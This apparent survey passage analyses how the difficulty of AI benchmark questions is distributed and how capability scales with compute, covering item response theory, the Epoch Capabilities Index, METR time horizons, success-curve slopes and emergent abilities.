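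Nobody seems to have tested whether the upper tail of fitted difficulties is exponential, normal or something else. The largest published sets of estimates were made for other purposes. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak et al., 2025) estimated 1PL difficulties for six datasets, each answered by more than 4,000 models, and used them to sort questions into ten equal groups and study whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) estimated difficulties for 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks to look for flaws in those benchmarks.

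The tail would be difficult to test with existing data. If every model fails a question, the answers put a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit. The estimate depends on the prior, the distribution that the researcher assumes before seeing any answers. A normal prior pulls the estimates for such questions towards a normal tail. In their study of repeated attempts, Truong and colleagues also dropped questions with extremely low success rates because these questions don't help to distinguish models, but they determine the exponent.

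On many older benchmarks, the best models' abilities are already beyond the tail of the difficulty distribution. Zhou and colleagues found that even in some of the harder tests, questions could have difficulties as low as 1 when the best models had abilities above 3. For each question, their item response model also includes the chance of guessing correctly and a ceiling on the success rate of even the most able AI model. A wrong answer key would put that ceiling below 100%, which makes the failure rate level off above zero. The last few percent of failures on a nearly solved benchmark may then depend more on errors in the benchmark than on its hardest questions.

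### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many benchmark results are available only as average scores, which ordinary IRT can't use. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treated each benchmark as if it were a single question:

score = σ(α · (θ − D))

A benchmark's difficulty, D, is the capability at which a model scores 50% on it, and the slope, α, describes how steeply scores rise with capability. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, is assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to fix the scale. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

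The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method but rescales the scores, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. The best models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

The fit uses no information about compute, so Ho and colleagues could afterwards compare the estimated capabilities with training compute. Within a family of models trained with the same methods, they again described capability as a straight line in the natural logarithm of training compute. The slope s averaged 0.168 over three generations of Meta's Llama models. At that slope, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, and moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better methods would take about 520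 times the compute. The slopes of the separate families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put that factor between about 190 and 6,300.

The frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. At the average slope, compute would have to grow 26-fold a year to produce the same gain. The researchers attribute slightly more than half of the gain to better methods, which is how they get the sixfold yearly saving in compute mentioned earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that much less compute data is available for closed models, especially recent ones. The slope therefore comes from a few open models and may not apply to frontier systems.

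Even for open models, the line may not be straight. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scores 15 points higher on the index than the 7-billion version. In Llama 3.1, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 10 points, and going from 70 to 405 billion adds only 3.5. Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 sizes on about the same amount of text, so compute grew roughly in proportion to parameters. The 90% intervals around these scores are 6 to 17 points wide, so the flattening could be noise. If the flattening is real, harder benchmarks require even more compute than the straight line implies.

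A benchmark's slope gives a rough measure of how widely its thresholds are spread. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* explains that a steep slope makes a benchmark sensitive only within a narrow range of capability. At s = 0.168, the score curve of a benchmark with slope α has a standard deviation of 4.7/α orders of magnitude of compute, which is 4.7 orders for WinoGrande and 1.2 for a benchmark with a slope of 4. These widths reflect both the spread between tasks and gradual improvement on each task, and average scores can't separate the two.

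The assumed S-curve also implies a power law. Far above D, failures fall as C^(−sα), so halving them takes about 62 times the compute at a slope of 1 and 4 times at a slope of 3. But Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which corresponds to log-uniform thresholds with an upper limit above which no failures remain. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%. Typical errors were about 10 percentage points, so the scores provide almost no evidence about the last few percent of tasks, where the two curves differ.

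### A scale that depends on its curve

The logistic curve is a modelling choice, and difficulty has no natural scale. If a researcher replaced every ability and difficulty with its exponential, a different curve would fit the same answers equally well, but an exponential tail of difficulty would become a power law. The type of tail is therefore defined only once a curve has been chosen.

Compute thresholds avoid much of this problem because the amount of compute at which models answer a question correctly half the time is the same on any ability scale. Stretching the scale by a factor of two doubles s and halves both λ and d, which leaves κ = sλ and the condition λ < d unchanged. For questions with thresholds inside the tested range of compute, ability is only an intermediate step in the calculation. For harder questions, the threshold is an extrapolation, so it depends on the curve used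 to extrapolate.

Researchers can also check whether a single scale is justified more easily with language models than with people, because a model can answer the same question 1,000 times as if for the first time, which lets them measure its probability of success. If success depends on only one ability, a model that is more likely than another to answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer every other question correctly too. In a textbook, the Stanford AIMS Lab explains how observed probabilities make such assumptions testable. The lab warns that sampling error and multiple abilities complicate the tests, that researchers still have some freedom in choosing the curve, and that a consistent scale may still fail to measure what its designers intended.

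### Who chooses the questions

The way designers choose a benchmark's questions can change its tail exponent. Suppose difficulty z in a field has an exponential tail with rate λ, and the designers include a question with a probability that falls as e^(−μz). The benchmark's tail then has rate λ + μ, and κ rises from sλ to s(λ + μ). If this selection doubled κ from 0.05 to 0.1, halving the failures would seem to take 1,000 times the compute instead of a million times. Designers who deliberately look for questions that current models fail would lower κ.

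Benchmark designers can't easily use human judgement to control the spread of difficulty either. Kordi and colleagues compared IRT difficulty with school grade, expert ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps, and found mostly weak correlations. The number of steps correlated with IRT difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, although both test mathematics. A test with an even spread of difficulty for students may therefore have a very different spread for models.

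The package that Kordi and colleagues used may be a weak point, because it was substantially less accurate than the alternatives in simulations reported in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026). The order of difficulty still seems meaningful, because newer models not used in the estimates scored lower on each harder group of questions.

IRT estimates a difficulty for each question that in principle doesn't depend on which other questions are in the test. This is the standard reply to the problem of selection. Someone who knows the mix of tasks in a particular job could reweight the questions to match it and calculate a new curve of returns. But reweighting can't make up for kinds of questions missing from the test, and Truong and colleagues caution that difficulties may change with how researchers run it.

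### More than one ability

A single ability score can't represent a model that is better at coding and worse at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken.

A single capability score works even less well when people are compared with models. Most people solve the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark almost perfectly and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore replaces the single capability with four, including one for abstract puzzles and one for scientific knowledge. The four-capability version predicted left-out scores much better than the single index. But only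 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs also produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions about which groups of people, and which successive models, should do better. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) makes a more systematic comparison, using answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions. It fits one general ability plus several narrower ones. From a new model's answers to 16 questions, this method predicted the model's average score on each of 112 other tasks with a mean error below 7 percentage points. Predictions based on a single ability were less accurate.

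A question that depends on a weighted sum of several abilities still has a definite compute threshold if each ability rises linearly with log compute, because the sum then does too. But the slope s varies from one kind of question to another. Two fields with the same spread of difficulty could have different tail exponents because models gain one ability faster than the other, so a benchmark that mixes them has no single value of κ = sλ.

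### Few models and many questions

Examiners developed IRT for tests with many candidates and relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks have many questions and relatively few models. Zhou and colleagues had 12 models, so they estimated four constants for each question from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. They also chose eight strong models and four weak ones, which leaves a gap in the middle of the ability range. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds margins of error to their method, which originally gave a single best value for each constant.

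Public leaderboards offer thousands of models, but Krumdick and colleagues note that most models on the leaderboard Kordi's team used are adaptations of a few base models. If many of them share the same mistakes, they provide much less information than the same number of independent models.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods on answers simulated under 18,000 conditions, using question properties and ability distributions from six popular benchmarks. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size but gave unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

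Researchers can work around the shortage of models by using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers, as Truong and colleagues did. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines both kinds of data without assuming a particular distribution for the probabilities. Using probabilities makes each model's answers more informative, but it doesn't fill gaps in the range of abilities the models cover. Estimating the difficulty of the hardest questions still requires models that sometimes answer them correctly.

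IRT can predict average scores well and still be too inaccurate to measure the tail of difficulty. The results of Krumdick and colleagues justify using it to estimate averages with less testing, and an error of 7 points is small enough for many comparisons. But normal and exponential tails differ mainly in the last 2% or 3% of questions, so that error is far too large to tell them apart. Doing so requires the answers to individual questions, which researchers often don't publish. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs those data.

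## Task length and the steepness of success curves

IRT estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of the same language models whose progress researchers want to explain. The time a skilled person needs for a task can be measured without using a language model. If longer tasks are reliably harder for AI, researchers can use task length to see how widely difficulty is spread and how gradually success falls as difficulty rises.

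### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, explains its use of this idea in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays experienced specialists to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits one curve per agent:

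P(success) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length and h is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve resembles the 2PL model with log length as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by agent instead of by question. The length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is h · (1/4)^(1/β). Both horizons are measured in human working time, and agents usually finish faster.

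METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to 30 hours. METR counts 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but it has timed people on only five of those and relies on estimates for the rest.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
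| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The other rows predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. On METR's figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days from 2023 onward, and every 89 days from 2024 onward.

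When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR researchers' later work extending the tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

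### Why the horizon grows exponentially

Suppose a test's tasks are spread evenly in log length from one second to 30 hours, a range of about 17 doublings, and a model solves every task shorter than its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon then adds about 6 percentage points to the score, so a horizon that doubles every 131 days represents the same progress as a score that rises by 17 points a year.

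The exponential growth in horizons depends on how difficulty rises with task length. If going from one minute to ten is as big a step in difficulty as going from one hour to ten, steady gains in ability multiply the horizon by a constant factor. The growth isn't merely a result of how METR chose its tasks. Adding more short tasks would raise every model's score but should leave the horizons about the same, because the curve predicts success at each length.

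*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the abilities of 26 AI systems with an IRT model, then rescales them to match the logarithms of METR's time horizons. The match is almost perfect (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart, which plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, is almost a chart of ability against time.

An exponentially growing horizon is also compatible with diminishing returns to compute. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, as Truong and colleagues found, then multiplying compute by the same factor every year adds the same amount of ability each year, and the horizon grows exponentially.

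Whether ability rises in a straight line over time is less certain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trends to METR's data: a straight line, an accelerating curve, a flexible power law and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the accelerating curve reaches it in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never does. METR rejects a levelling-off curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown. The lack of such a sign is a reason not to forecast a slowdown, but the data can't rule one out.

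The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a different set of tasks and gets a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's figure since 2023, but it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours instead of METR's 12. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. None of the variations it tried changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also affect the doubling time.

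### How well length predicts difficulty

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the latent difficulty of tasks and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete them. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on METR's 228 tasks by fitting a flexible curve instead of assuming a line. Difficulty rose almost linearly with log time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

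They tested the flexible curve by repeatedly leaving out whole families of related tasks and predicting the results. It did better than a straight line on all 12 measures, mostly because it predicted better for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the time of GPT-4. They also warn that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond 30 hours. If much longer tasks turn out to be only slightly harder, horizons will rise sharply without much gain in ability.

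Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, even where length predicts difficulty well on average. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, close to the model's horizon on an earlier version of the suite. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each task, it would have had mixed results on most of them.

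Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in the whole data set. If task length alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So as a model's ability grows, its chance of success on a single task changes more abruptly than its average success rate on tasks of that length. By the width rule, the spread of difficulty at each length makes the average curve flatter.

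Moss concluded from this variation that METR overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold, because its curve described only a typical task of each length. METR's staff replied that they fit the curve to every task of a given length, so it already reflects most of the variation. Moss then withdrew that description of their method. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's.

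Task length is a poor predictor of difficulty in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between the time humans take to answer questions about videos and AI success on those questions.

### Steep curves and flat curves

The slope of the success curve determines how suddenly AI becomes able to do tasks of a given length. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, contrasts two patterns. With a steep curve (a crashing wave), a model nearly always succeeds on tasks well below its horizon and nearly always fails on tasks well above it. As the horizon grows, tasks near it go from mostly failed to mostly solved. With a flat curve (a rising tide), success rates differ little between short and long tasks, and progress raises them slowly at all lengths.

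The study drew its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept those in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these into specific assignments, and 41 language models answered them. Workers with experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that an AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

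The July 2026 version of the paper by Mertens and colleagues uses 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 assignments. Workers accepted 60% of the answers. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, which is a fall of 6.6 percentage points from a 60% success rate. In the March version, which used about 17,000 ratings, the decline was 0.31.

METR's curves are much steeper. Its March 2026 analysis implies that Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so the log-odds of success fall by 1.4 for each tenfold increase in task length. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's original horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a fall of 1.9.

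Steepness also determines how much the horizon grows for a given gain at a fixed task length. If progress raises the log-odds of success by δ a year at every length, and the log-odds fall by s per tenfold increase in length, the horizon grows by δ/s orders of magnitude a year. The table applies this formula to Opus 4.6's slope with METR's trend since 2023, and to the MIT study's frontier models, whose slope was slightly steeper, at 0.31.

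| | METR | MIT study |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 4.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Yearly gain in log-odds at a fixed length | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| Success after a year on tasks now at 50% | 76% | 60% |
| Years for tasks of one length to go from 10% to 90% | 3.7 | 10.7 |

The horizon doubles faster in the MIT study even though the success rate at each task length rises only about a third as fast. When the success curve is nearly flat, a small upward shift moves the 50% point to much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. On tasks of about an hour and a half, frontier models' success rate rose from 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

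"Crashing waves" also exaggerates how suddenly success rises in METR's data. At the faster pace METR has measured since 2024, success on tasks of a given length would take about two and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. That is quick relative to a career, but too slow to be a jump between two model releases. Success on a narrow group of similar tasks could rise faster, because part of the gradual rise comes from differences between tasks of the same length.

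Newer models shift the curve without changing its slope much in either dataset. METR's analysis predicted left-out tasks best when all models shared one slope, and Mertens and colleagues found nearly equal slopes for models from before and after the start of 2025. In the MIT study, however, models with over 100 billion parameters had a steeper curve than smaller ones (0.32 against 0.23), because they outperformed them mainly on short tasks. More parameters alone seem to have helped less with long tasks than newer methods did.

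### Tasks, noise or graders?

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, four times the slope in their own data. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks, which take a few seconds and which almost every model can do, only changed the slope to −0.99. Mixing weak and strong models could also flatten a curve, but the MIT curves for individual models were mostly as flat as the combined curve.

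The subject matter doesn't explain it either. The slope was −0.29 in the MIT study's computer and mathematical occupations, which are the closest to METR's field. It was −0.39 in personal care and indistinguishable from zero in about half of the job families.

Noise in the task lengths is a stronger candidate explanation, because misjudged lengths mix easy and hard tasks together and flatten the success curve. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the typical worker would have to misjudge a task's length by a factor of 5.5 to flatten the slope from −1.08 to −0.27, which they considered implausible.

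Their simulation overestimates how large the errors need to be, though. It adds errors to the reported lengths as if those were the true lengths, but the reported lengths already include the workers' errors, so the true lengths must vary less. Reported lengths ranged from half an hour at the 10th percentile to 25 hours at the 90th. With that much total variation, a typical error of a factor of about 2.4 would be enough.

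METR found that about 80% of its researchers' time estimates were within a factor of four of the measured human times, which implies that they were typically off by a factor of about two. If the MIT study's workers were that accurate, noise would make a true slope of about −0.5 appear as −0.27. That would explain part of the gap but leave a factor of two unexplained. Noise affects METR's slope less because its tasks span a wide range, from seconds to 30 hours. Even so, METR's rough correction for noise would steepen Opus 4.6's curve from 1.4 to about 1.8.

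The assignments probably matter more. In one from the March version, which a worker rated as a week's work, the model had to design a leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A person doing that job would have to gather information and settle details with colleagues, whereas the model received the facts in a paragraph and had to describe a design in at most 700 words. If assignments compress long jobs like this, the reported length overstates the model's work, and long tasks look easier than they are. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit might instead have made the curve steeper by hurting performance on long tasks. But 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit seldom mattered much.

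METR's agents have to produce something that passes an automatic check, often after many actions that depend on earlier ones. A worker reading a plan can't run it, and may accept one that would fail in practice. Random misjudgments by graders also flatten a curve. If graders wrongly accept a quarter of bad answers and reject a quarter of good ones, true success rates of 80% and 50% appear as 65% and 50%, which more than halves the difference in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues expect grading errors to have little effect on their estimates, but the same worker rated all five answers to an assignment, so there is little evidence in the data of how often two workers would disagree.

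Nobody has yet applied both kinds of grading to the same long tasks, so we can't say how much of the contrast comes from the graders. METR has found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. This shows that grading affects the level of success, but it doesn't establish an effect on the slope.

### Errors in a chain of steps

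The standard argument for steep curves uses the same model as Sinha and colleagues, in which any mistake in a chain of steps makes the whole task fail. With N steps and an error probability of ε per step, the chance of success is

(1 − ε)^N ≈ e^(−εN)

If the number of steps is proportional to task length t, the success rate is 2^(−t/h), where h is the time horizon. The table compares this prediction with three flatter curves.

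| | Success at a tenth of the horizon | At the horizon | At ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rate on every task | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Error rates that differ between tasks | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Slope fitted to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Slope of the MIT study | 57% | 50% | 43% |

A single error rate predicts a much steeper curve than METR finds. It would put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at nearly four hours, rather than the 70 minutes METR found. Part of the discrepancy comes from odd failures on easy tasks. When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours.

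Differences between tasks can explain much of the rest. If the error rate per hour of work follows an exponential distribution across tasks, as in the second row, average success is exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1. Averaging makes the exponential decline more gradual, as it does for Murre and Chessa's learners. Opus 4.6's β of about 0.6 would require a somewhat wider spread of error rates or some noise in the task lengths.

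Mertens and colleagues offer another explanation for flat curves. They let the number of critical steps, where an error makes the whole attempt fail, grow as task length to the power γ. A task ten times as long might then have only two or three times as many critical steps. They also let the number of steps a model completes before failing vary between attempts, which gives a logistic curve with slope −γ/σ, where σ measures that variation. If the error rate is constant instead, the MIT slope implies that a task ten times as long has only about 1.2 times the total risk.

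The two explanations differ on how much a small reduction in per-step error lengthens the horizon. Suppose ε falls from 1% to 0.5%. If steps are proportional to length, the horizon doubles, even if error rates differ between tasks, as long as they all halve. If γ is 0.5, the horizon quadruples. If γ is 0.1, it grows about a thousandfold, although the model can complete only twice as many steps as before.

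Gains in success at a fixed task length also depend on how much the tasks differ. With a single error rate, halving it four times raises success on a given task from 10% to 32%, 56%, 75% and then 87%. On Opus 4.6's fitted curve, doubling the horizon raises average success on tasks of a given length from 10% to only 14%. Success may rise sharply on a few of those tasks and hardly change on most.

GPT-5's split between tasks it always solved and never solved suggests that differences between tasks account for at least part of METR's slope. The slope alone isn't enough to determine how γ contributes, and agents that test and repair their work don't fit either version exactly. A more direct test would be to count the mistakes agents fail to repair per hour of human work on short and long tasks. A constant rate would support the idea that the chain grows in proportion to task length, while a falling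 rate would mean that longer tasks have relatively fewer critical steps.

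## Emergent abilities: jumps on single tasks and smooth averages

A wide spread of thresholds can explain why average scores rise smoothly. But by the width rule, the average would rise smoothly whether single tasks improved gradually or suddenly, so jumps on single tasks need a separate explanation. Experiments on these jumps also show how well researchers can predict when an ability will appear.

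### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have. One test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at about 10^23 operations.

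| Ability | Model family | Compute of the first model clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

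These thresholds span a factor of about 100, but the list is a poor measure of how widely difficulty is spread. It leaves out tasks that improved steadily, and it shows only which two successive models each threshold falls between. For four- and five-digit sums, those two models differed by a factor of 13.

The Word in Context benchmark shows how hard such jumps are to predict. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded with about eight times the compute and no major change of architecture. A spread of task difficulty is consistent with this jump but could not have predicted when it would happen, because a task that every model fails could have a threshold anywhere above the largest model's compute.

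Wei later collected many more cases in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, including 67 from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks, and 51 from MMLU. Many exam subjects rose above chance between roughly 10^22 and 5 × 10^23 operations. A wide spread of difficulty would have scattered these rises over a larger range, so this clustering suggests a shared cause, or thresholds that lie close together.

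### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the jumps mainly to the way researchers score answers. As with independent errors in a chain of steps, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
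|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that already gets half the tokens in each answer right, on average, would still score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the scoring metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of being required to be perfect, the jump gave way to steady improvement. With the strict scoring but many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if each digit has about the same independent chance of being right. The paper also shows that choosing a suitable metric can create "emergent" abilities in image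 models.

They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use these metrics. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

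The formula explains why success comes late better than it explains why it comes suddenly. Suppose the loss on each token of the answer falls as C^(−a), where C is training compute. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% then requires the loss per token to fall 22-fold, however long the answer is. On a logarithmic compute axis, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right without making it steeper. At a = 0.17, typical of the reducible loss on ordinary text, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 76 million times the compute. A rise within a tenfold increase in compute would require a to be about 1.3. A model that improves that quickly must therefore be learning the answer's tokens far faster than text in general, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

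Where this account holds, it is more useful for forecasting than most alternatives, because someone who measures accuracy per token in small models can extrapolate it and calculate when models will start to get long answers right. The account doesn't require tasks to vary in difficulty, although differences in answer length would make them vary.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where errors can't accumulate over a long answer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows steady progress. A model that gets nine digits out of ten right is of little use to someone who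 needs correct sums, so its usefulness still jumps even if nothing sudden happens inside the model.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found delayed improvement even with finer metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested saved copies on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against pretraining loss (the average loss on the training text) instead of compute. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores.

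Scores on eight datasets, including tests of reading and common sense, improved steadily from the start. Scores on MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers checked two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answer (lower is better), began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect knowledge. On a four-option test, a model that always chooses A with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 show ability.

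They apply the same argument to the 2023 evidence that LaMDA's jumps disappear under the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better on the four tasks shown than assigning equal probability to every option, which would weaken the case that the jumps were an illusion.

Du's team found more of a bend than a jump, since scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. A wide spread of difficulty can produce a bend if it has a minimum, as a log-uniform spread does. But it doesn't explain why exam questions and mathematics problems share a threshold. Du's team suggests that these tasks are harder than the other eight, which is plausible, but they didn't measure difficulty independently of the score curves. The answer format can't fully explain the threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading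 test with a multiple-choice format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start.

A loss threshold helps with forecasting only after some model has crossed it. Researchers can then use a scaling law to calculate which other combinations of model size and data will reach the same loss, provided the training text and tokens are the same. Small errors in the threshold can cause large errors in the compute estimate. If the loss floor were 1.7 and the compute exponent 0.17, putting the threshold at 2.2 when it is 2.1 would understate the compute required by a factor of 3.7.

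Some thresholds come from a model's structure rather than from the scoring rule. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task with adjustable difficulty, where each level of difficulty requires a minimum number of layers. In this case, the designer can calculate the required depth from the difficulty and so predict which models can't succeed.

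The model size needed for an ordinary task also depends on how the model works through the problem. Wei's team cites an experiment in which writing out intermediate steps, after suitable training, helped models with only 40 million parameters do eight-digit addition. Training these models took about 1/3,500 as much compute as training the GPT-3 model that first managed four- and five-digit sums.

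### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Researchers usually plot one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed. In one experiment, 200 models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse order with hints about position, and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

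The smallest models all failed on the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score rose more gradually. The share of runs with at least 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose steadily, except when the number of layers went from two to three.

A scaling curve drawn from single runs can therefore look abrupt or smooth by chance. On a similar task that involved counting, one seed produced a sudden jump across model sizes and another a nearly straight line. In a hypothetical example, the chance of a successful run is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. If a researcher trains one model at each size, 57% of such series will show a single clean jump, at a size that varies from series to series. In another 41%, the ability will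 appear and then disappear in a larger model.

Strict scoring doesn't explain the two groups. The runs still formed two groups when Zhao's team also used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the correct answer.

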